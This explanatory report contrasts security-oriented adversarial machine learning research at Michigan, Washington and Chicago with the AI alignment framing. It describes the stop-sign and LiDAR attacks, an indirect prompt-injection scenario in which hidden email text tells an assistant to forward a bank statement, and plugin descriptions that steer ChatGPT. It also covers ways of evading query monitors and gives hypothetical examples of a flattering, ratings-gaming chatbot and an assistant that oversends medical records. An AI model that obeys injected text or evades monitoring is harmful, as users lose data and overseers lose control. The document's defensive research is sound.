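# Security-oriented adversarial machine learning groups at Michigan, Washington and Chicago, and how they stand towards AI alignment

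## Who are these groups, and how does a security framing differ from an alignment framing?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. Researchers at the universities of Michigan, Washington and Chicago have done some of its best-known work. They came to it from computer security and networking, and they usually describe it in those fields' terms, such as attackers, users and privacy. AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, has a separate history and vocabulary, although both fields now study the same language models and sometimes the same failures.

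### The three groups

Two professors lead the work at Michigan. Atul Prakash chairs the university's Computer Science and Engineering division. He lists his interests as the security and privacy of emerging systems, including cyber-physical ones (where software controls machinery), and efficient, secure machine learning. Several of his recent papers concern efficiency alone. Z. Morley Mao is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science who works on networks, mobile systems and their security. Mao leads or co-leads projects at the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (CCAT), all of which concern automated or connected vehicles and the roads they use. In March 2026, Mao was holding office hours for CCAT's *Module 3*, a course unit on vehicle cybersecurity. The two professors sometimes publish together, most recently on making large language models more efficient.

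The Washington group is the Security and Privacy Research Lab at the University of Washington in Seattle. Franziska Roesner, a full professor, co-directs it. Roesner (2026) describes her subject as the security and privacy problems that end users face with existing and emerging technologies. Tadayoshi (Yoshi) Kohno co-directed the lab from 2006 to 2025. He joined Georgetown University on 1 August 2025 and holds a chair in computer science and a research professorship in the Center for Digital Ethics there, according to Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*. He continued to collaborate with Washington as an affiliate professor, and in June 2026 he sat on the committee of a doctoral student there, as the UW Security Lab reported. His work from before August 2025 counts as Washington's, and much of what he has published since belongs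 to both universities.

Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, both Neubauer Professors of Computer Science, run the SAND (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data) Lab at the University of Chicago. Zhao has worked mostly on the security and privacy of machine learning since 2016, and his faculty profile gives his current focus as protecting "human creatives" from generative AI. He and Zheng are best known for Glaze and Nightshade, two programs that alter an artist's images so that AI models learn the wrong things from them. Zheng works on a wider range of topics, according to her faculty profile, including copyright protection, the detection of fake content, the security of deep learning systems, and the privacy risks of sensors in phones and headsets. Zhao is also founder and president of ETCH, a nonprofit that campaigns for human creativity and ethical AI, according to his 2026 speaker's biography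 for LightBox Expo, an artists' convention.

The Michigan and Washington groups are directly linked. Prakash and Kohno co-authored the 2018 study in which stickers on a stop sign made a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. Another co-author, Earlence Fernandes, completed his doctorate under Prakash in 2017 and then joined the Washington lab as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the UW Security Lab.

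### The terms each side uses

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the nearest thing to a standard reference on attacks. It defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Such attacks differ from ordinary hacking, such as stealing a password to a face-recognition database. Wearing patterned glasses that cause the face-recognition system to identify the wearer as another person, for example, exploits what the system learned.

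The glasses are also an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model misreads it, without changing the model itself. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, if spammers open thousands of accounts and report their own messages as "not spam", a filter that learns from those reports will begin to let the messages through. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, a guide from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), sorts attacks by this difference in timing, separating poisoning, which interferes with training, from attacks that target a model already in use.

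A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. A lock with a backdoored face-recognition model might work normally for months and then open for any stranger who wears a certain yellow badge. An attacker can plant such a rule by poisoning the training data or tampering directly with the model. In *Hidden Rules in Neural Networks as Attacks and Adversarial Defenses*, Zhao, Lopes and Zheng (2022) point out that backdoors are hard to find because almost anything in the physical world could be the trigger. Testing the lock on employees' faces would not reveal that the badge opens it. The researchers also proposed using backdoors for defence, an early sign of how readily the Chicago lab adapts attacks for protection.

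All of these attacks assume a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what they can do and who or what needs protection. In *Computer Security and Privacy*, a set of teaching slides from 2020, Roesner has students name the assets, then the possible adversaries, then the threats and vulnerabilities, before they estimate the risk. The right advice for the owner of a home security camera, for example, depends on the adversary. Strong encryption of the video may be enough against a burglar in another city, but it does nothing against a former partner who still knows the password.

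The basic worry in alignment doesn't require an adversary. A company might train a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users, and the chatbot might learn to flatter them because flattery earns high ratings. The company would then have the ratings it measured but not the behavior it wanted. Alignment researchers often connect such failures to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to and including extinction. Misalignment and catastrophic risk are separate ideas, though. A flattering chatbot is misaligned without being a catastrophe, and a person could cause a catastrophe with an AI system that did exactly what he asked.

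The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is alignment and catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Cisco (2025), a company that sells AI security products, dates current discussion of AI safety to the mid-2010s, when rapid progress in machine learning raised questions about its effects on society. The community began somewhat earlier, with writers who argued during the 2000s that machines more intelligent than people might escape human control. Philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, later funded much of its growth. All of this happened outside the security conferences where Prakash, Roesner and Zhao built their careers, which partly explains why the two sides use different words for similar things.

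### The two framings on five points

The table sets out the usual emphasis on each side. Individual researchers depart from it all the time.

| | Security framing | Alignment framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who causes the harm? | A person or organisation that attacks or abuses the system | The system itself, through a flaw in its objectives or training |
| Who needs protection? | Particular users and bystanders, and the system as an asset | Users and developers; in the catastrophic case, society or humanity |
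| Over what period? | Products in use now, and technologies that may spread within 15 years or so | Present models, and more capable successors with no fixed date |
| What counts as evidence? | A working attack, a measurement, a study of affected people | Unintended behaviour in tests, and arguments about future systems |
| What is the remedy? | Isolation, limits on permissions, detection, protective tools | Changes to training and objectives, tests of behaviour, human oversight |

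The first row has the best support in the literature. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a 2024 position paper, traces the division to two threat models: security researchers mostly assume a deliberate adversary, and safety researchers give much of their attention to accidents. It gives underspecified objectives as a typical source of such accidents, as with the chatbot above. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between unintentional failures and intentional attacks, but acknowledges that technical and policy writers use "safety" and "security" inconsistently or interchangeably. A report for policymakers from Educated Guesswork has the same split, with one chapter on systems that misbehave spontaneously and another on systems under attack.

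The sharper version leaves out misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a capable model to build a weapon or commit a crime. Many people in the AI safety community also worry about this. Misuse involves a human adversary, but one who leaves the AI system intact and uses it against somebody else. So we can't tell which community a piece of research comes from just from the presence of an adversary.

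On the second row, the three university groups differ from much of the security industry. Cisco starts its definition of AI security from the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and adds accountability. The aim is to protect the system, and by extension its owner. Roesner starts from end users. Kohno, in an earlier statement of his aims, wrote that he wanted to protect the users of future technologies, and his studies have covered refugees, patients and survivors of harassment. Zheng goes furthest, because for her the company that owns the model may itself be the attacker. The summary of her 2025 TEDxChicago talk describes changes to digital content that can "shield us from AI exploitation" and mentions rebalancing power.

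The usual definition of alignment has a gap in the same place. It refers to what "developers or users" intend, as if the two always wanted the same thing. If a shop designs its shopping assistant to steer customers towards overpriced goods, the assistant is aligned with its developer but works against its users. A researcher with Zheng's outlook would see this conflict at once, because she starts by asking who has power over whom. An alignment researcher can see it too, but only after specifying whose intentions count.

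Some security researchers study future harms, as alignment researchers do, so the third row is not a simple split between present and future. Kohno, for example, describes his method as imagining the world in 5, 10 or 15 years, working out what harms might arise, and studying them before they do. He and his colleagues began research on the security of augmented reality in 2011, before Google had announced its Glass headset. The two fields differ more in how they reason about the future. Kohno picks a kind of device or service that he expects to spread, obtains an early version where he can, and looks for its weaknesses. Alignment researchers more often start from a general increase in capability and ask which of the faults visible today will grow more dangerous if models become better at planning and at acting on their own. Their forecasts cover more ground but are much harder to check.

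This affects what each side accepts as evidence. Roesner's slides summarise the study of existing technologies as "attack and measure". One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, even if it reveals little about how often anyone will exploit it. A single strange output proves much less about alignment, because alignment claims are usually about tendencies. Researchers need to see the behaviour recur across many situations and rule out simpler explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction. If the claim concerns models that nobody has built yet, experiments can support it only when combined with an argument about how present systems resemble later ones. Security researchers, who are used to demonstrations, sometimes find such arguments weak, but they face a similar problem when they infer real-world risk from a laboratory attack.

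*AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists robust testing and ethical alignment as remedies for safety problems, and adversarial modelling and cryptographic defences as remedies for security problems. Developers trained language models to refuse harmful requests, which the 2024 position paper treats as work that the safety community championed. Security researchers then found inputs that got past the refusals. A model may therefore behave well with ordinary users and still give way to a determined attacker. A carefully defended system can also fail its own users when nobody is attacking it.

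### One failure seen from both sides

Suppose an assistant reads a person's email and can send messages for her. She asks it to summarize the morning's mail. It writes the summary and also forwards her bank statement to an address she has never seen.

A security researcher would look first for a planted instruction. Perhaps one of the morning's emails contained a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement. The language model receives the user's request and the text of her emails as one long stretch of words, and nothing in it reliably marks which words are her instructions. Vassilev and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts text where the assistant will read it and never types anything into the assistant. Web browsers with built-in AI agents are also at risk. Roesner and David Kohlbrenner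 have studied these browsers, and the UW Security Lab reports that malicious websites could use some of the agents to get around the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading a user's data on another.

In the threat model for the email case, the asset is the private mail and the adversary is anyone who knows the user's address. The adversary has no access to the model and doesn't need any. The researcher then asks about permissions: why the assistant could open bank statements when its task was to summarise the morning's mail, and why it could write to a new address without asking. The designer could let one component read incoming mail and another send, with a narrow channel between them, or could make the assistant ask before it writes to a stranger. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues took the first approach in IsolateGPT, a system that keeps the parts of a language-model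 application separate. Kohno has since worked on permissions, with a study of the part users play in granting them and a system called Janus, which helps researchers analyse how different ways of managing permissions relate to different user behaviours.

An alignment researcher looking at the same event asks why the model acted against its user's intent. The user asked for a summary, and no reasonable reading of that request includes sending her bank statement to a stranger. Something in training left the model disposed to follow any instruction it read, regardless of who wrote it. The remedy would be to train it to treat the contents of an email as information and to follow only its user's instructions.

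So far the two accounts are compatible, and a sensible company would act on both. They differ when there is no attacker. Suppose no email contained a hidden line. The user asked the assistant to settle a dispute with her insurer, and it sent the insurer her complete medical history because more documents seemed likely to close the case faster. The security researcher's first question now has no answer. The alignment researcher's question still applies, because the model pursued the task in a way its user would never have approved. This case would also fall outside the NIST document, since Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without adversarial use. Their taxonomy does include "misaligned outputs", but as one of the things an attacker can cause.

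Permissions still matter in the second case. An assistant that can't open medical files can't send them, whatever its reason for trying. The security remedy therefore has the advantage of working even if nobody understands why the model did what it did. But useful assistants need broad permissions. Someone who wants help with an insurance claim has to let the assistant read medical records and write to the insurer, and the outcome then depends on which records the model selects. Tight permissions can prevent most of the harm from an assistant with a narrow job. The wider the job, the more safety depends on the model's judgement, which is what alignment researchers study.

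### What "safety" means to each speaker

The word "safety" causes more confusion than any of the technical terms, because all of these people use it, but in different senses. In the AI safety community it usually refers to alignment and catastrophic risk. Cisco uses it for systems that behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values, which includes much that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Governments have been no more consistent. The Japanese guide to attacks is about security but comes from an AI Safety Institute, and the NIST document lists authors from both a US AI Safety Institute and a UK AI Security Institute. The British institute also hosts the secretariat for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI and its risks. That report also uses a method from security, since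 it recommends threat modelling as a way to find vulnerabilities, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

At Washington "safety" often means online safety. Grace Brigham, a doctoral student in the lab, gave a talk in August 2026 on the online safety of at-risk users in the age of AI, which suggests concerns such as harassment and abuse. The word can also mean physical safety. In 2008 Kohno and his colleagues published a security analysis of a wireless medical implant, where an attack could injure the patient. Kohno has also used the word in a third setting, as a member of the AI Safety Steering Committee at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, in 2022 and 2023. His membership shows contact with an organisation that works on AI safety, but it isn't evidence of his views on extinction.

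At Michigan, "safety" usually refers to vehicles. Noah Curran and Ryan Feng, then a doctoral student of Prakash's, ran a reading group there on what Curran describes as the "safety and security" of autonomous vehicles. Two of the four projects that CCAT lists for Mao have both words in their titles, and the other two have "cybersecurity". *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) describes a detector in the road infrastructure that recognised attacks on the timing of vehicle data with 96 percent accuracy in live operation, on average 1.4 seconds early. Zhi-Li Zhang, who led that project from the University of Minnesota, said in CTS's *Researchers urge 'digital guardrails' to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks* that a hacked computer may cost its owner money, but a hacked vehicle can be "a life-or-death problem". A reader from the AI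 safety community who looked up one of the projects with "safety" in its title would find research on preventing car crashes.

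## How do the Michigan researchers frame attacks on machine learning?

Prakash and Mao mostly treat an attack as a way to find faults in an engineered system before they hurt someone. The best-known example is the stop-sign study, which Prakash's group carried out with Washington, Berkeley and other partners in 2017 and published at a computer-vision conference in 2018. Other researchers have since tried the same method on commercial cars.

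### The stop-sign study

By 2017 researchers knew that tiny changes to a digital image could make a neural network misread it. They knew less about whether such changes would still work outdoors, where distance, angle and lighting vary. Some had printed altered images and photographed them, and one team had fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames, though under fairly steady conditions. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on a real, full-sized sign for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

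The researchers gave four reasons for choosing road signs: signs are visually simple, which makes changes hard to hide; they stand in conditions that nobody controls; they matter for road safety; and an attacker who can't get into a car's computer can still tamper with a sign. They wanted to help others build more robust vision models and to raise awareness of the risks facing future physical systems that learn.

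Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for a single sticker pattern that works in many photographs at once. It minimises this sum:

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the image and M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to the places where stickers will go. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term pushes the classifier towards the attacker's target, y* (here "Speed Limit 45"). J measures how far the classifier's output is from y*, and 𝔼 averages that distance over photographs of the sign from different positions and in different light, along with artificially cropped and brightened copies. T shifts and rotates the stickers to match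 the sign in each photograph. A pattern that works from only one position does badly on the average, so the search moves away from it.

The researchers ran the search twice. The first time, the mask covered the whole sign and the penalty favoured a few concentrated changes, which revealed where the classifier was weakest. For the second search, they placed a smaller mask over those areas and shaped it like graffiti so that the stickers would "hide in the human psyche".

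The researchers tested the altered signs on two classifiers they had built, one for 17 common American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs swapped in. They had full access to both. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the road test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An image counted only if the classifier correctly classified the unaltered sign under the same conditions.

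| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The figures are the share of images that the classifier labeled as the speed limit the attacker had chosen. For the abstract stickers, 100 percent means all 15 photographs, though some of the results were close. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37 percent and "Stop" 31 percent.

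No car made a decision in any of these tests, and the researchers cropped each image by hand around the sign. When they cropped more or less at random, the success rate for the abstract stickers fell to an average of 70 percent on the American classifier and 60 percent on the German one. A real car needs an object detector to find the sign before reading it, and another team had reported that such signs did not work well against detectors. Eykholt and his co-authors did not test detectors in this study, but said an improved version of RP2 had since fooled one.

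### What later tests on real cars found

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cited several works that found altered signs were not then a threat to the detectors more common in autonomous vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what its authors called the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system.

In the broadest test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands and drove them at 5 mph across a rooftop car park towards altered signs. They couldn't see the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public models and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They wanted the cars to miss the sign altogether rather than read it as a speed limit.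 Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on every run, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, and one of them used RP2. So the 2017 method can stop a production car from detecting a sign, but this test gives no reason to expect that it will work on most cars.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it, since one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Memory can't be the full explanation, though, because the fourth car had no such memory and still resisted every attack.

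The same memory helps an attacker make a car detect a sign that doesn't exist, because the system retains a single false reading. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or street art to people but that a car recognizes as traffic signs. They report a 97 percent success rate on the sign-recognition systems of two production vehicle brands. That rate is much more worrying than Wang's, but it covers two systems and a different kind of attack.

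Neither result shows how often a car would crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a component miss its target more than 70 percent of the time but did not affect the full driving system once tracking, planning and control were included. People close to the Michigan group have done much of this checking. Qi Alfred Chen, a co-author of both production-car papers, earned his doctorate at Michigan, according to UC Irvine, and has worked with Mao on other vehicle sensors.

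### How Prakash and Mao describe their work

According to his profile at the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering (MICDE), Prakash works on "the efficiency and robustness/security of machine learning systems" and of computer systems more broadly. The profile first describes his work on efficiency, which involves training models on less data and making them sparser so that they need less computation. It then describes his security work as finding weaknesses to help whoever builds the system, including to "find safety concerns before they occur". According to the profile, the stop-sign study inspired GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on defending machine learning against deception. The London Science Museum displayed the sign to teach visitors about the blind spots of learning algorithms.

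Prakash also came to machine learning fairly late in his career. His CV lists publications on spyware and malware detection in the 2000s, smart-home platforms in 2016, Indian payment apps in 2020 and internet censorship in 2024. Among these publications, a neural network appears as one more component that an attacker might exploit. He has taught a graduate course on "trustworthy machine learning" with his doctoral students, but neither his web page nor the MICDE profile mentions alignment or catastrophic risk. The omission shows how he presents his research, but we can't infer from it what he thinks of those subjects.

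Mao's papers are more specific about who might get hurt. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou, Mao and colleagues studied lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional map of the road. An attacker at the roadside or in a nearby car can fire extra pulses to add false points to the map. The team targeted Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Existing spoofing methods failed because the false points covered too narrow an angle for Apollo's neural network to identify them as an obstacle. Using standard optimisation to find better positions for the points produced a fake obstacle about 30 percent of the time. Combining this with sampling of many possible positions raised the rate to about 75 percent.

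They warned that a phantom obstacle may make a car brake suddenly, injuring its passengers or causing a rear-end collision, or may keep a car waiting at a red light from ever moving off, blocking the junction. Both attacks worked in Apollo's simulator with recorded driving data, assuming the attacker knew the system's inner workings. They proposed fixes for the vehicle system's engineers, who could filter out reflections from the ground, and for the designers of the sensor and the model.

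A follow-up, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, 2020), dropped the assumption of inside knowledge and still reached a success rate of around 80 percent. It also proposed a defense based on the fact that a real car blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it, a pattern that false points don't follow. Checking for this pattern cut the success rate to 5.5 percent, and building it into the model's training cut the rate to about 2.3 percent.

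A project poster by Mao, Chen and Feng, *Exposing and Mitigating Security/Safety Concerns of CAVs* (connected and automated vehicles), lists hardware manufacturers, software developers, security companies and policymakers as the intended users of such results. The project would give them a platform to test products against the latest attacks, and would support best practices and standards. The researchers expect carmakers to help fix their cars, but also want regulators to have the evidence.

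### Defending the system around the model

Kevin Eykholt and Amir Rahmati, two of Prakash's former students from the stop-sign team, later criticised the research tradition that the study had helped to build. Their paper *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) came from IBM and Stony Brook University, so it doesn't state the Michigan group's position. It lists their own stop-sign paper among attacks that give the attacker "extremely privileged access" to the model.

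The Michigan researchers complain that reviewers hold defence papers to a stricter standard than attack papers. A new defence has to survive an attacker who knows everything about it and can query the model without limit, while an attack paper can simply assume such access. At two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks that fool models with altered inputs and only 4 on defences against them.

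One of those attacks aimed to hide a hospital employee's snooping from software that flags suspicious access to patient records. Even the weaker version required knowing 30 percent of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor working all week would see about 140 of them. Somebody in the IT department might have the rest, but could bypass the detector entirely.

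The Michigan researchers conclude that engineers should defend a model as one part of a larger system. An attacker usually has to probe the model with many nearly identical inputs before an attack works, so the model's operator could respond to repeated attempts much as banks and email providers lock an account after a few wrong passwords. To test this, the researchers used Blacklight, a detector from Zhao and Zheng's lab in Chicago that compares each new query with recent ones. Without monitoring, all 100 trials of each attack succeeded. When Blacklight monitored a model already trained to resist attacks, it detected 93 of 100 trials of one common attack and 87 of 100 of another. It raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands.

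An attacker could still get past the detector almost every time by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this would take more time and money. Prakash's own group had already argued in the title of a 2023 paper that such defences "Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks". Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring may only slow an attacker down, but argue that a delay gives the defender time to respond. Monitoring would do little against stickers that somebody prepared at home using a public model. Against those, the car's other parts have to help, as the memory for signs apparently does in some production cars.

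The argument is weaker for a general-purpose language model. A car's designers know what the car should do at a junction and can build checks around that, but a chatbot may receive almost any request, and there may be nothing outside it that can recognise a bad answer. A developer could use a second language model to check the first, but according to MICDE, Prakash's group showed in 2024 that attackers could manipulate language models despite such guards. If the developer has released the model for anyone to run themselves, nobody can monitor the queries either. Limits on permissions, as with the email assistant, still help when the model acts through other software, but they do much less when the text itself is harmful.

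Eykholt and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injection "the new face of adversarial evasion", and note that people keep finding ways past the filters. They also write of "safety alignment, a.k.a. adversarial training", which treats the two as the same. The phrase fairly describes some training to refuse harmful requests, but it leaves out failures that happen without an attacker.

### Public criticism of AI companies

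There is little evidence of what Prakash and Mao think of AI companies. Prakash comments once on a company's conduct on his own page. With Facebook's privacy problems in the news, he suggests that readers revisit a 2008 paper in which he and his students warned about access to social-network data. He doesn't mention Facebook's AI. The MICDE profile of Prakash and the CCAT profile of Mao contain no criticism of AI companies. Both professors have published attacks on named commercial or open-source products, but reporting a flaw in Baidu's Apollo doesn't show what they think of Baidu. Prakash also spent six months as a visiting research scientist at Google in 2017 and 2018, which doesn't show his opinion of the industry either.

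## How does the Washington lab decide which AI harms matter?

Kohno's aim of protecting the users of future technologies gives his lab a reason to study a technology early, but doesn't determine which of its harms to study. Kohno writes that he tries to stay one step ahead of the "bad guys", and his work on cars was an early success. In 2011 he, Roesner and colleagues showed that they could remotely take control of a 2009 Chevy Impala, including its brakes, through connections such as Bluetooth and its mobile-phone link. According to the UW Security Lab, carmakers including GM hired entire security teams as a result.

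Kohno's work also covers harms that do not come from an attacker, although the phrase "bad guys" suggests that every harm does. When he and his colleagues interviewed people with cardiac devices, they found that some proposed security measures could themselves cause harm by affecting a patient's self-image, sense of dignity or psychological comfort.

### Roesner's list of worries

On 8 May 2024, Kohno opened a panel on AI and security research in Seattle. The hosts included the university's Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit on whose board he sat. In the transcript, *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (UW Tech Policy Lab, 2024), he recalls that US export rules once made him too scared to share cryptographic code he had written as a student. He became an EFF client in 2003 while analysing a voting machine's software, and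 he doubted his team would have had the confidence to go ahead without the EFF's guidance. His opening remarks were about researchers' freedom and did not criticise AI companies.

Roesner was more critical. She showed a slide she described as "Stuff Franzi is worried about". Her first worry was that developers were putting language models into larger systems without asking about security and privacy, and so "remaking the security mistakes that we all should have learned from". She thought people paid too much attention to the models and too little to the surrounding system, such as permissions and how user data moves between components.

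Her second worry was personal data. Companies can use it to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and to make important decisions about them. The more data a company has, the more it can do and the more data it can collect. She doubted that TikTok's recommendations had any deep secret behind them beyond a lot of data.

The third was generated content, including sexual images of real people made without their consent and disinformation in text and audio. She also feared that in 20 years people would wear headsets that mixed such content into their view of the physical world. She did not list loss of control over advanced AI, but leaving it out of a short talk to an EFF audience is not evidence that she dismisses it.

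Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, asked Roesner which privacy harms kept her up at night. Roesner's answer included online advertising, which in her view has a privacy problem but no security problem, because "it is working as designed". She said nobody is exploiting anything, "unless tricking a human is hacking".

This remark doesn't fit easily into the security framing, which involves an attacker. The designers of online advertising want the data collection, so they have no flaw to fix. A researcher can keep the framing by treating the advertising company as the adversary, much as Zheng does with the owners of AI models. But then the "attack" is the company's ordinary business, and the researcher has to explain what is wrong with it without a break-in to point to. Roesner does this by pointing to consequences. She treats privacy as a right, but said that people who don't start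 from that view need to hear what harm a violation can lead to.

The lab has measured harms that no attacker caused. Yeung, Roesner and Kohno examined more than 8,000 advertisements on 90 websites to see how they worked with screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. In more than half, the text descriptions of images were missing, empty or uninformative. Blind people told Yeung in interviews that the advertisements were hard to get away from.

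### Attacks in the ChatGPT plugin store

Roesner's first worry came partly from a study of ChatGPT plugins. In March 2023 OpenAI began letting other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins. A travel company's plugin, for example, could look up flights. Each plugin came with a description in ordinary English. ChatGPT used the descriptions of the plugins a user had switched on to choose which one to call and what data to send it.

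In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) tried to list everything that could go wrong. They started by writing down what the plugins, the users and the company running the language model could each do. Plugin developers, for instance, ran the software on their own servers, so they could change it after OpenAI had reviewed it. The researchers assumed that no party could trust another, and that even the platform might divert requests meant for a plugin or keep a plugin's data for itself.

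They then collected known attacks from the web, phones and smart homes that might carry over, and looked for new ones by starting from an attacker's goal and working back to ways to reach it. They sorted the results by goal and by who attacks whom. Finally, they compared the list with 268 real plugins from OpenAI's store and a few later ones, reading each plugin's specifications and trying out the suspicious ones. They revised the list when they found a new attack or found that an imagined one couldn't work.

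| Parties | The attacker's goal | Plugins with the potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Collect users' data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
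| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |

The examples vary in seriousness. One plugin for managing remote servers asked users for their password or private key, which would let the plugin's developer log in and do anything on the server. Another turned conversations into PDF files and sent the full text, including a password the researchers had typed, to its developer's server. That plugin's privacy policy said it collected no personal information.

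Other examples depended on the plain-English descriptions. Expedia's description contained an instruction to "ALWAYS" use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers also switched on two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT still sent their questions to Expedia without asking which they preferred. The description for AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, required ChatGPT to reply only in English. ChatGPT then answered an Urdu question in English, although the user had only switched the plugin on and never used it. An answer in the wrong language does little damage, but a malicious developer could have sent a worse instruction the same way.

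In one case the language model itself was probably at fault. The researchers switched on two shopping plugins and asked for shoes, and ChatGPT listed the same products for both. The links to one of the shops didn't work, and that shop turned out to sell beauty products, so ChatGPT had very likely made up the results.

The numbers in the table are for plugins that could do harm, and don't show that any did. Iqbal and colleagues say some risks may come from bugs or poor practice, and they couldn't establish malicious intent behind a suspicious duplicate plugin. Their evidence is stronger on the store's design than on how plugin developers behave.

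The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were also at risk. They also learned that at least one plugin developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it. The two sides seem to have disagreed partly about who needed protection, since a plugin that collects its users' passwords may not damage OpenAI's own systems.

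The researchers called OpenAI's review process "frail" and suspected that nobody had done a systematic threat analysis when designing the plugin system. Their criticism concerns engineering and is far narrower than that made of AI companies by Emily Bender, a linguist at the same university. OpenAI has since replaced plugins with a similarly structured feature.

### Keeping apps apart, and what it costs

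When Cohn asked on the panel what getting it right would look like, Roesner answered, "Can we get it right? I don't know." She then pointed to phones and web browsers, which used to give every program access to the whole machine and now keep programs apart. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of isolation on language-model apps. Wu and coauthor Iqbal were at Washington University in St. Louis, not the University of Washington in Seattle.

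Suppose a user asks her assistant to email a file from her cloud drive. In an ordinary system, one language model reads both apps' instructions and all their data together. In IsolateGPT, a central "hub" receives the request, selects the email app, and passes it only the necessary data, with the user's permission. The email app runs in its own compartment, or "spoke", with its own language model and memory. It can't open the cloud drive, so it has to send the hub a fixed-format request for the file, and the hub asks the user before passing the request on. The components that carry these messages contain no language model, which makes them much harder to redirect with an instruction hidden in an email. The hub also compares each request with its initial plan and warns the user if one is unexpected.

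The researchers ran 1,598 attacks, 544 of which they had added to an existing test set. Against a similar system without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user approved the request anyway. The tests did not measure how often users would do so, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of such requests. They also found that most attacks failed even without isolation, which they attribute to the language model's own guardrails, so part of the protection came from the model's training.

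Isolation also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a user told a health app about his heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma, and later booked a flight through a travel app. Both apps had requested personal data without specifying which kind. The ordinary system gave the travel app his medical history. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the user refused, he had to enter his travel details by hand. The researchers include such accidents in their threat model because they see vague language as a danger in its own right. This brings them closer to the alignment researcher in the earlier insurance claim example, although their remedy is still to restrict access.

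IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the ordinary system but took longer.

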